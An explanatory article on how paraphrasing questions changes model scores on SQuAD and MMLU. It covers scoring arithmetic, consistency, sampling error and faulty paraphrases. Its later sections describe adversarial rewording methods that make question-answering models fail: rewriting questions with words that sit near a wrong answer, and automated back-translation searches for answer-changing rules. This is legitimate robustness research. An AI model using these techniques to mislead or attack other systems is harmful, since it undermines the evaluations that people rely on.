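# How rewording questions changes scores on SQuAD and on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU

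## What SQuAD and MMLU measure, and what a reworded question tests

Researchers at Stanford University released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) in 2016 to measure reading comprehension in computer systems. It has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The system receives a passage and a question, and must return the stretch of the passage that answers it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other universities published Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) in 2020. It has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. MMLU supplies no passage that holds the answer, so a system has to know the answer or work it out.

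SQuAD and MMLU became standard tests for AI systems. Both give each question in one fixed wording, though people outside a test phrase the same question in many ways. A researcher can reword the questions, keep the correct answers and run the test again to see how much a score depends on the original phrasing. The result depends on the system's grasp of language, but also on the scoring rule, the quality of the rewordings and chance.

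### The SQuAD task

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 question-answer pairs based on 536 articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on a measure of how pages link to one another. Online crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". The system can choose any span of the passage as its answer and gets no list of options, so this kind of task is called extractive question answering.

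SQuAD's instructions told crowdworkers to write questions in their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting, so each question is already a rewording of some sentence in its passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand, and all of them differed in vocabulary or structure from the sentence containing the answer. In a third of them, the main link between question and sentence was a synonym ("called" against "referred to"), and in 64% the sentence structure differed. The team's simple statistical model scored lower the more a question's structure differed from the passage's, while people did equally well however large the difference. Rewording a question again can move it closer to the passage or further away, so it won't necessarily make the question harder.

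SQuAD has three parts, and no article appears in more than one. In version 1.1, the training part has 87,599 questions, the development part has 10,570 from 48 articles, and the test part has 9,533 from 46 articles. Stanford keeps the test part private, so outside researchers generally alter questions from the development part. Additional crowdworkers answered the development and test questions, so each of those questions has at least three reference answers.

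*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with 53,775 added questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. On each of these questions, a system scores 1 if it declines to answer and 0 if it gives any answer.

### How SQuAD scores an answer

SQuAD has two scores, exact match and F1. The official scoring script for version 1.1, which the software platform Hugging Face hosts, computes F1 in six steps:

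1. Normalise the system's answer and the reference answer: put both in lower case, delete punctuation, delete the articles "a", "an" and "the", and remove extra spaces.
2. Count the words that the two have in common. Word order is irrelevant, and a repeated word counts twice only if it occurs twice in both. If they share no word, F1 is 0.
3. Divide the number of shared words by the length of the system's answer. This is precision.
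4. Divide the number of shared words by the length of the reference answer. This is recall.
5. Take the harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Do this for every reference answer to the question and keep the highest value.
6. Average over all questions and multiply by 100. A question without an answer from the system counts as 0.

Exact match uses the same normalisation and also takes the best reference answer, but gives 1 for identical text and 0 for anything else.

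One SQuAD passage about forces in closed systems mentions the "Second law of thermodynamics", "nonconservative forces" and the "transfer of heat". Suppose a question's only reference answer is the four-word phrase "Second law of thermodynamics". Four possible answers would then score as follows.

| System's answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the second law of thermodynamics | 4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 1 |
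| second law | 2 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| transfer of heat | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| nonconservative forces | 0 | 0/2 | 0/4 | 0 | 0 |

Most readers would accept "second law", but it loses a third of the mark. "Transfer of heat" is wrong but still earns 0.29 because it shares the word "of" with the reference. If one crowdworker had highlighted only "second law", that answer would have earned full marks, so a system's score also depends on how much text the crowdworkers happened to mark.

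People also lose points on SQuAD for choosing a slightly different span of text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others' and got 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match on the test set. Most of the mismatches came from where the answer began or ended, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement. Exact match is the stricter measure. In an example from a Stanford course handout, "Einstein" against "Albert Einstein" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. Critics add that F1 can reject a correct answer altogether if it uses different words from the reference.

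A one-point drop in F1 after rewording can mean that some answers became wrong or only that some became shorter. On SQuAD's 10,570 development questions, average F1 falls by one point if about 106 fully correct answers become fully wrong. It falls by the same amount if about 317 answers shrink from four words to two, as with "second law", even though readers would still consider them correct.

### The MMLU task

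*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions that students collected from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The test set has 14,079 questions, at least 100 per subject. One mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers the answers 75, 76, 22 and 23. Some questions describe a scenario, such as a patient's symptoms or a legal dispute, but the scenario only sets up the problem.

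The MMLU score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the system picks the right option out of four. Random guessing gives 25%. The original experiments mainly tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it up to five solved examples, then the question with its options, and a final line reading "Answer:". They counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of A, B, C and D, as its choice. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions stayed close to 25%. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, a figure based partly on educated guesswork. By mid-2024 the strongest models were scoring about 88%.

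Rewording a SQuAD question changes how it matches the passage supplied with it, whereas rewording an MMLU question changes the cue a model must use to recall something from its training. If the training data included the original MMLU question, the model may have learned the phrasing along with the answer.

The two tests are also scored differently, so equal drops in score don't necessarily mean that a rewording affected the same share of questions. An MMLU answer is right or wrong, with no partial credit and no boundary to misplace. Suppose a rewording makes a system guess randomly on 8% of the questions, all of which it used to answer correctly. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it would still get about a quarter of them right, and accuracy would fall by about 6 points. Random guessing earned only 4.3 F1 in SQuAD's original tests, so the same change there would lower F1 by nearly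 8 points.

### Paraphrase, oversensitivity and overstability

A paraphrase here is a reworded question that should have the same correct answer as the original. Much of the trouble comes from rewordings that accidentally change the answer. One SQuAD passage tells how, in January 1880, Nikola Tesla's uncles raised money to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is Prague. "To which city did Tesla relocate in 1880?" has the same answer. "Which city did Tesla leave in 1880?" is nearly as close in wording, but its answer is Gospić. If a careless writer or a paraphrasing program included that version with Prague still as the reference answer, a system that correctly answered "Gospić" would score 0 on it.

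This difficulty shaped an influential early study of SQuAD's weaknesses. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, considered paraphrasing as an attack on SQuAD systems and decided against it, on the ground that most edits to a sentence do change its meaning. They left the question alone and added a distracting sentence to the passage. In explaining that choice they drew a distinction that later work on rewording relies on:

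- **Oversensitivity** is changing the answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Their model for it came from image recognition, where a little noise that no person would notice can make a program label the same picture differently.
- **Overstability** is keeping the answer when a change in the text should alter it. An overstable reader treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as the same statement.

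A paraphrase test can reveal oversensitivity but shows almost nothing about overstability. A crude system that picks the passage sentence sharing the most words with the question will pass any rewording that keeps the key words, but it will also choose any false sentence that contains them.

Relying on matching words can make a model both change its answer when a question is paraphrased and choose a wrong span that shares words with the question. In *DuReader_robust*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested for both faults in Chinese, using questions and texts from the search engine Baidu. They tested three models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to mark answer spans. The more words a paraphrase replaced, the more often the models changed their answers. Two of the three also made more errors when a misleading span in the passage shared more words with the question. Both patterns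 are what such reliance would produce. In one example, a model built on Google's BERT correctly picked opaque amber as more expensive than clear amber. When the question was reworded to ask which "has the higher price" and the order of the two ambers was reversed, the model picked clear amber.

### Net change, gross change and consistency

Most studies report the scores before and after rewording and the difference between them, which is a net figure. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After rewording, 5 of those 80 answers become wrong and 2 of the 20 wrong answers become right. The score falls 3 points to 77, but at least 7 answers have changed. If 5 had become wrong and 5 right, the score would have stayed at 80. More than 7 answers may have changed, because the system may have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 18 questions it got wrong both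 times, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

In the Chinese data, the three readers changed their answers on 16% to 23% of the paraphrased questions. For the reader built on RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, the rate was 16.4%, and its F1 was 75.2 on the paraphrased questions, 9 points below its 84.2 on the ordinary test set. The F1 comparison is loose because the paraphrases cover only a sample of that test set. The rates of changed answers are also high because Tang and colleagues kept half of the paraphrases for having changed the answer of at least one of two models.

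Consistency measures changes in answers directly. It is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer under every wording, whether right or wrong. In the example of 100 questions, it is at most 93%. Consistency alone doesn't show ability, since a model that chose option A on every MMLU question would be perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time.

Consistency across wordings and accuracy can also move in opposite directions in real models. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to restate each question and check that its answer held under the restatement. On mathematics questions, the typical spread of the model's accuracy across three wordings of one question shrank from about 26 points to about 20, but its overall accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

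Any consistency figure depends on how many wordings the researchers tried, since each extra wording gives the model another chance to fail. In an experiment in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a small model answered a set of factual questions and failed on 84 of them when given one paraphrase of each. When the same model was given five paraphrases of each question in that set, it failed on at least one wording for 182 questions.

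The standard for a correct answer matters just as much. Choi put 3,899 MMLU questions to the same Llama model in three wordings, the original and two written by other AI models. The model succeeded on a wording only if it chose the right option in all eight of the random orders in which Choi listed the options. On 707 questions (18%), it succeeded on one or two wordings and failed on the rest. Some of those mixed results must come from the order of the options, so 18% is best read as an upper bound on the effect of wording alone on this model.

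### Sampling error

A test is a sample from all the questions that its makers might have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a score that is a simple proportion p of n questions, such as MMLU accuracy, the usual size of this error is the standard error:

SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time, the true score lies within a margin of 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test with a score of 50%, where the standard error is 4 points. At 88% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the margin is only about half a point either way. Many rewording studies use a subset, and at 80% on 1,000 questions the margin is 2.5 points. *evalci* (2026) warns that on a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

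The standard error formula for a proportion needs two corrections on SQuAD. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the formula tends to overstate the error, because F1 takes values between 0 and 1 and so varies less than scores that are only right or wrong. But SQuAD questions come in groups about the same passage, and a system that misreads a passage may miss several at once, so 10,570 questions give less information than 10,570 independent ones would. Correcting for grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test with grouped questions, but raised it by only a tenth on a third test. For SQuAD, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, found an average margin of error of 0.6 F1 points either way on 7,938 new questions, without correcting for grouping.

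Rewording experiments use the same questions in both versions, so researchers can compare the results question by question, which removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. Suppose the scores in the fall from 80 to 77 each came from 1,000 questions. If the two sets of questions were different, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −0.6 to 6.6 points, and chance could explain it. If the questions were the same, and 50 answers turned wrong while 20 turned right, the interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6 points. This advantage shrinks as more answers change in either direction. If 150 turned wrong and 120 turned right, the net drop would still be 3 points, but the interval would include zero.

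Language models also add noise, because many choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently when asked it twice. Some of the changes that follow a rewording would therefore have happened without it. Choi avoided this by making the model always take its most probable next word. The alternative is to ask each original question twice and measure how often the answer changes. Only changes beyond that rate can come from the new wording.

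## Neutral rewordings of SQuAD questions

A neutral paraphrase is one written by a person or program that has not checked which wordings make a system fail. A drop in F1 on such paraphrases estimates how much worse a system does when a user phrases a question differently from the crowdworker who wrote it. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) built a test set of this kind from the SQuAD 1.1 development set. They reworded the questions by machine, paid people to check the results, and tested three fine-tuned models on both the original and reworded questions.

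### How Gan and Ng built the test set

Gan and Ng trained a neural network to paraphrase questions. The network takes a question and a suggestion, a word or phrase that the paraphrase should contain. They trained it on about 350,000 pairs of similar questions from the site WikiAnswers and about 280,000 examples from Quora. In one Quora pair, the first question ends in "connected to my wifi" and the second in "connected to my wifi network". The network learned to produce the second question from the first and the suggestion "wifi network".

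To reword a SQuAD question, the researchers followed four steps:

1. Look up each phrase of up to six words in PPDB, a database of millions of paraphrase pairs, and keep the alternatives that score above 0.25 on its measure of equivalence.
2. Give the network the question together with each alternative in turn, which yields several new versions.
3. Score each version for similarity of meaning with a separate model, and discard any that does not score above 0.95.
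4. Ask people whether the remaining versions mean the same as the original.

One original question was "The European Court of Justice cannot uphold measures that are incompatible with what?" The network replaced "incompatible" with "inconsistent" in one version and with "not compatible" in another. A further version says that the court "has not been able to uphold" such measures, which describes the court's record instead of a limit on its powers. This changes the meaning slightly, though probably not the answer, and the similarity model did not filter it out.

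For the human check, Gan and Ng drew 3,000 paraphrases at random, two or three for each original question. Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each paraphrase on a five-point scale for sameness of meaning and for fluency. Although the paraphrases had already passed the 0.95 filter, workers agreed or strongly agreed that the meaning was the same in only 78.1% of the ratings, and that the English was fluent in 78.6%. Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if both raters accepted its meaning, then picked one at random for each original question. This left 1,062 reworded questions, about a tenth of the development set. Gan and Ng did not require fluency, so some of these questions may be in clumsy English.

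### How far the scores fell

BiDAF (2016), DrQA (2017) and BERT (2018) all did worse on the reworded questions. BERT had been trained on large amounts of general text before it was trained on SQuAD, and it scored above people on the benchmark.

| Reader | F1, original | F1, reworded | Drop in F1 | Exact match, original | Exact match, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 3.15 | 83.62 | 79.85 |
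| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 2.00 | 67.33 | 65.25 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 3.34 | 67.80 | 63.84 |

By exact match, BERT answered about 888 questions correctly before rewording and about 848 after, a net loss of 40. BiDAF lost 42 and DrQA 22. BERT started nearly 14 F1 points ahead of the others, but its score fell about as much as BiDAF's. BERT's shortfall from a perfect F1 grew the most in relative terms, by a third, compared with 14% for BiDAF.

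Gan and Ng call the drops significant but report no statistical test. A rough test is possible using the net losses, because the margin of error depends on how many questions switched between right and wrong in either direction. Chance could explain BERT's net loss of 40 questions only if more than about 400 of the 1,062 had switched, which is implausible. For DrQA's net loss of 22, about 126 switches (12% of the questions) would be enough. DrQA's drop is therefore less certain than the other two, and the gap between 2 and 3 points is not good evidence that DrQA handles rewording better.

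Some failures followed very small edits. The model correctly answered "Second law of thermodynamics" to the SQuAD question "What is the law of thermodynamics associated with closed system heat exchange?" When "associated with" became "related to", the answer changed to "nonconservative forces", a phrase from the same sentence of the passage. A typical model gives each word in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, then returns the highest-scoring span. Changing two words in the question can shift those probabilities enough for another span to score highest, even if the correct one had led by a fair margin.

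The 1,062 questions seem fairly typical of SQuAD. BERT scored 90.78 on their original versions and 91.00 on the whole development set, and BiDAF's two scores were similarly close, though DrQA scored about 2 points lower on the selected questions. In *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa later trained their own BERT on a slightly smaller part of SQuAD's training questions. It scored 85.7 F1 on Gan and Ng's reworded questions and 87.9 on the full development set. These are different sets of questions, but the earlier BERT scored only 0.2 points lower on the selected originals than on the full set, so most of the 2.2-point gap probably comes from the rewording.

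Alting von Geusau and Bloem (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*, also found that several models did worse on an existing set of paraphrased questions. They plotted the models' numerical representations of paraphrase pairs and concluded that every model except BERT struggled to recognise the pairs as paraphrases. But BERT's score fell in the Singapore experiment, which suggests that a model can represent two questions similarly and still answer them differently.

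These results are limited as evidence about ordinary users, because the 0.95 filter removes any version that strays far from the original question. The drop of 2 to 3 points comes from small edits, mostly a changed word or phrase. Scores fell much further on Gan and Ng's separate adversarial set, which they wrote by hand to mislead the models.

### Adding one word

An even smaller edit had a larger effect in an experiment at Amazon. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually", chosen at random, before the main verb of every question. "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who really was the Norse leader". They ran the test on SQuAD 2.0 and four other reading datasets, with a separate copy of BERT fine-tuned on each. The table gives F1 for this test and for four others in which they damaged the passage or the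 question.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Filler word added | Passage sentences shuffled | First half of question | First word only | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
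| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |

Sen and Saffari write that adding filler words to questions lowers scores by 2 to 5 points, but their table shows a wider range. Of the five datasets, SQuAD had the largest drop, at 6.1 points. Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, dropped 5.9. The SQuAD test had 11,873 questions, so sampling error can't explain a drop of that size.

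This drop is about twice what BERT lost on Gan and Ng's paraphrases, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody checked whether the filler words preserved the questions' meaning, and "Who really was the Norse leader" hints that the obvious answer is wrong. SQuAD 2.0 also gives no partial credit on its unanswerable questions, so a small change in how readily the model declines to answer can change the average score a lot.

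Another of Sen and Saffari's tests shows that a single word can have this effect. They negated every question, turning "was" into "wasn't" or adding "never", and kept the old answers as the reference, so a low score was good. The SQuAD model scored 2.0, while the Natural Questions model scored 68.9 and mostly kept giving the old answer. In the SQuAD training data, 85% of questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" have no answer in the passage. Sen and Saffari attribute the SQuAD model's low score to this pattern, which taught it to decline questions with those words, rather than to an understanding of negation. They did not look for a similar pattern with "really" or "actually", which may account for part of the 6.1 points.

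### Removing words

The right-hand columns of the table concern the opposite fault, overstability. A model that relies on the question should score very badly without most of it. The Natural Questions model still scored 50.3, two thirds of its usual score, with only the first word of each question, and the SQuAD model scored 36.4 with half of each question.

The SQuAD model scored 49.5 with no question at all, but a system that always declined to answer would score about 50, because roughly half of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions have no answer. Sen and Saffari say the score rose from 22.8 with one word to 49.5 with none mainly because the model did better on unanswerable questions. The scores for partial questions are better evidence that the models can find answers without reading the whole question.

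They can do so partly because knowing the kind of answer wanted can be enough to find it. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that looked only at the first word of the question and returned the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and the first place for "where". It scored 30.0 on SQuAD. Word overlap also helps when a question has an answer, as more of the five models answered correctly when more of the question's words occurred in the passage. On unanswerable questions, fewer models recognized that there was no answer as the overlap rose.

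These shortcuts affect what a rewording test can detect. If a model needs only "who" and a passage that names one person, rewording the rest of the question won't change its answer, and the model will look robust. If it relies on word overlap between the question and the passage, its score will depend on whether the new words occur in the passage. A small drop in F1 after rewording could occur with either shortcut.

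Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered the SQuAD model's score by 5.1 points, less than adding filler words to the questions did. Sen and Saffari also trained a model on SQuAD data in which half of the answerable questions had a random wrong answer. They note that it scored 73.9, better than the normally trained model's 69.5 on questions with filler words. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the 73.9 covers only answerable questions and the 69.5 covers all of them. Measured from the matching baselines, the wrong answers lowered the score by 4.6 points and the filler words by 6.1, so the wrong answers still had the smaller effect, but by a narrower margin.

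### Distance from the original wording

Gan and Ng's filter kept the new questions close to the old ones, and Sen and Saffari added one word at a time. The Chinese dataset *DuReader_robust* covers a wider range of rewordings because Tang and colleagues took their paraphrases from Baidu's search logs. A program retrieved past queries similar to each test question, a second model ranked them by how close they were in meaning, and crowdworkers discarded the false matches. This left about 1,200 questions that Baidu users had typed.

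Tang and colleagues scored the readers by the different prediction ratio, the share of paraphrases that a reader answers differently from the original question. For pairs of wordings, this ratio equals 100% minus consistency. An answer counts as different even if its span is only one character longer. BERT had the highest ratio at 22.7%, RoBERTa had the lowest at 16.4%, and ERNIE, a Baidu model comparable to BERT, had 19.9%.

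The researchers measured how much each paraphrase differed from its original by computing the F1 score between the two questions, where a low score means few shared words. They grouped the paraphrases by this score, and for all three readers the ratio rose as the overlap fell.

They also sorted 100 randomly chosen paraphrases by type to see which changed ERNIE's answer. Reordering words or replacing function words such as prepositions changed 1 of 12 answers. Substituting synonyms changed 6 of 35, adding or removing content words 7 of 30, and combining several kinds of change 7 of 23. The samples are too small to rank the last three, but they suggest that changes to content words matter more than changes to word order.

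DuReader_robust is not a neutral set, since half of its paraphrases were chosen because they changed the answer of a reader built on ERNIE or RoBERTa. If the researchers had tested the same trained readers that they used for the selection, the ratios for ERNIE and RoBERTa would add up to at least 50%, but they add up to only 36%. The tested readers were probably separately trained copies, in which many of the original changes did not recur. If so, part of a reader's sensitivity to a given wording is due to chance in its training run. The link between distance and changed answers is harder to attribute to the selection, because it also holds for BERT, which was not used to select paraphrases.

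### How faulty paraphrases inflate a drop

All these results assume that the reworded question still has the old answer. If it doesn't, a system can lose marks for reading correctly. Let f be the share of faulty paraphrases in a test set, s the score on the sound ones, and w the score that the faulty ones earn against the old reference answers. The measured score is then:

measured score = (1 − f) × s + f × w

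Suppose two readers each score 90 on 1,000 original questions, and sound paraphrases lower both scores by 2 points, so s is 88. Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 paraphrases are faulty, like the question about the city that Tesla left, which still has Prague as its reference answer. A careful reader answers the reworded question and scores 0 on those 50. Its overall score is 0.95 × 88 = 83.6, an apparent drop of 6.4 points when the true drop is 2. An inattentive reader misses the change and gives its old answers, which still score 90 on the faulty questions. Its overall score is 83.6 + 0.05 × 90 = 88.1, a drop of 1.9. With 5% of the paraphrases faulty, the careful reader therefore appears more than three times as fragile as the inattentive one.

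By the same arithmetic, about 34 faulty paraphrases among the 1,062 in Gan and Ng's set would account for BERT's whole drop of 3.15 points if each one turned a fully correct answer into a zero.

The number of faulty paraphrases that got past the two raters is unknown, but the 78.1% acceptance rate allows an estimate. If each rater accepts 90% of sound paraphrases and 10% of faulty ones, and the two err independently, then about 85% of the 3,000 paraphrases must have been sound, and only about 2 of the final 1,062 would be faulty. If raters accept 30% of faulty paraphrases, about 28 would be faulty, enough to explain up to 2.6 of the 3.15 points. More could have got through if the raters tend to make the same mistakes. But many changes in meaning don't change the answer, as with the court that "has not been able to uphold" certain measures. Most of BERT's drop is probably real, but the published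 figures aren't enough to be sure.

### How researchers check the meaning

Requiring two human raters to agree is a fairly strict check by the standards of the field. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, surveyed how rewordings were checked for equivalence in eight published benchmarks, nearly all in mathematics. Three have a single wording per question, so there was nothing to check. Among the other five, one was checked only for fluency, one only for structure, and one not at all. Only GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, had human annotators judge the variants, with a figure of 90%. Thomas and Thomas list no benchmark with a proof of logical equivalence or a comparison of errors across models, the methods they recommend.

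FormInv shows that a plausible paraphrase can change a statement's meaning. It consists of true mathematical statements that OpenAI's GPT-4o reworded under instructions to preserve the logical content. One statement was that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o's version was that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false, since 3 divides 2 + 4 but neither 2 nor 4. Models that correctly called the new statement false were marked wrong. Of 15 paraphrases that varied connecting phrases in this way, 7 were wrong. Removing those 7 lowered the models' failure rate on that kind of rewording from 22.2% to about 11%.

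Thomas and Thomas find such errors by looking for paraphrases that most models get wrong after answering the original correctly. On MathCheck, a published benchmark, they flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases (3.1%). Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second to last among four models, because it had given the expected answer to three of them and most of the other models had not. The new order means little, because the models were only a few questions apart and each question is worth about 0.8 points.

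Their method can also mistake a sound paraphrase that most models find hard for a faulty one, and it can miss real faults. One flagged question had changed half an hour a day to 30 minutes a day, and all four models then failed to convert the units. Thomas and Thomas count that as a fault in the paraphrase, though a critic could say that a rewording test is meant to find such failures. When Thomas and Thomas read some of the MathCheck questions by hand, they found four more errors that the automatic method had missed because the models still gave the expected answers. One paraphrase had replaced "four times as old as" with "four times more than".

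Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who studied newer systems in *Same Question, Different Answers*, argue that earlier work often lacked rigorous validation, so some apparent inconsistency may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning ("meaning drift"). They had an OpenAI model generate the paraphrases and a language model judge whether each one asked for the same information. A separate model then tested whether each version logically implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers also discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, whereas Gan and Ng's filter favoured close copies. A few per cent of the remaining items may still be faulty, which is about the size of the drops that such studies measure, but stricter checking with several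 judges did not change the conclusions.

The readers in the SQuAD and Chinese experiments date from 2016 to 2020. Researchers have since tested language models on reworded questions, including some from SQuAD. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, factual and mathematical questions without passages, with random variation in the answers turned off. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, a range that includes the drops of BERT, DrQA and BiDAF. Individual answers changed much more. On one set of factual questions, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings of each question. But for 23% of the questions, the two methods gave different outcomes (right, wrong or declined to answer).

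## Rewordings chosen to produce errors

An adversarial paraphrase keeps a question's meaning but uses wording chosen because a system is likely to fail on it. Some researchers work out how a system finds its answers and write questions that exploit this. Others try many wordings and keep the ones the system gets wrong. On SQuAD, the first method has lowered fine-tuned models' F1 scores by roughly ten times as many points as neutral rewording did.

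### Word matching

On SQuAD, researchers most often exploit models' reliance on word matching. A fine-tuned model tends to identify the type of phrase the question calls for, such as a date or a person, and then return the phrase of that type with the most question words near it.

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, tested this account on the answers of six leading systems, two of them versions of BiDAF. All six gave an exact match on 5,874 of the 10,570 development questions (56%), which the researchers called easy. None gave even a partly correct answer on 429 questions (4%), which they called hard. They then scored how well simple features separate the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

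The school grade level of the text scored only 0.53 at telling easy questions from the rest, so passages that are hard for people were not especially hard for the systems. The number of question words close to the correct answer scored 0.60 on the same comparison, and 0.70 at telling easy questions from hard ones. When the answer was a name, date or number, 72% of questions were easy, compared with 44% of the others. The share of easy questions fell as the passage contained more phrases of the same type as the answer.

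The correct answer to the question "When will Roman numerals be used again to denote the Super Bowl number?" is "Super Bowl LI", but all the systems returned the only date in the passage, the day the league announced its plans.

Word matching is a good strategy on SQuAD. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) found in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* that 76.3% of SQuAD answers lie in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. The BiDAF model scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. But on three of five multiple-choice datasets, a different model did slightly worse when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. On RACE, a set of English exam questions, its accuracy was 40.8% on such questions and 43.3% on the rest.

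Larger models rely less on word overlap. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, had crowdworkers rewrite 365 SQuAD 2.0 questions to share more words with the passage. They trained two sizes of ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, to judge whether a passage answers a question. Both models recognised about 90% of the answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, where the shared words are misleading, the smaller model was right 54% of the time and the larger one 71%.

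### Borrowing words from beside a wrong answer

Gan and Ng wrote their adversarial set to exploit word matching. They went through SQuAD development questions by hand and looked for passages containing a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. When they found one, they rewrote the question using words near the wrong answer in the passage.

One passage says that 826 instalments of the television series Doctor Who "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for high-definition television (HDTV) from a 2009 special onwards. The model correctly answered 2009 to the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", but answered 1963 when the question was reworded as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

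The years 1963 and 2009 are both the right type of answer. The original question shares the series name with the sentence about 1963 and "HDTV" with the sentence about 2009. The new version adds "since", "been" and "televised", which all appear within a few words of 1963. A person would see that "HDTV" still makes 2009 the correct answer, but more of the question's words now match the text around 1963.

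Gan and Ng wrote 56 such questions and compared the three readers' scores on them with their scores on the 56 originals.

| Reader | F1, original | F1, adversarial | Drop in F1 | Exact matches, original | Exact matches, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 26.13 | 46 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 32.08 | 40 of 56 | 22 of 56 |
| BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 43.25 | 42 of 56 | 17 of 56 |

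With only 56 questions, the scores are imprecise. BERT's exact match was 82% on the originals (95% interval 70% to 90%) and 57% on the adversarial versions (44% to 69%). Pairing each original with its adversarial version gives stronger evidence that the score fell. BERT got only 10 originals wrong, so at most 10 answers can have changed from wrong to right, in which case 24 changed from right to wrong. Even that split is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the drop is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 14 to 36 points if no answers changed from wrong to right, and from about 6 to 44 if ten did.

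Gan and Ng do not mention independent raters for these 56 questions, though they used two per question for the neutral set. Some of the rewrites may therefore have changed a question's meaning. Faulty rewrites could explain BERT's whole loss only if there were at least 14, a quarter of the set, which is a lot for questions that the researchers wrote by hand.

### Searching for wordings that change the answer

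A researcher can also look for failures without any theory of how the model works. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, built a program that needs only the model's answers. It works in five steps:

1. Translate a question into Portuguese and French and back into English, which yields many candidate paraphrases.
2. Score each candidate for closeness of meaning and discard the low scorers.
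3. Put the remaining candidates to the model until one changes its answer.
4. Turn each change that worked into general rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the candidate rules include replacing "What" with "Which" everywhere, and replacing it only before a noun.
5. Drop any rule that preserves the meaning less than 90% of the time, then choose a small set of rules that together break as many different questions as possible.

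The score in step 2 for a paraphrase x′ of a question x is:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

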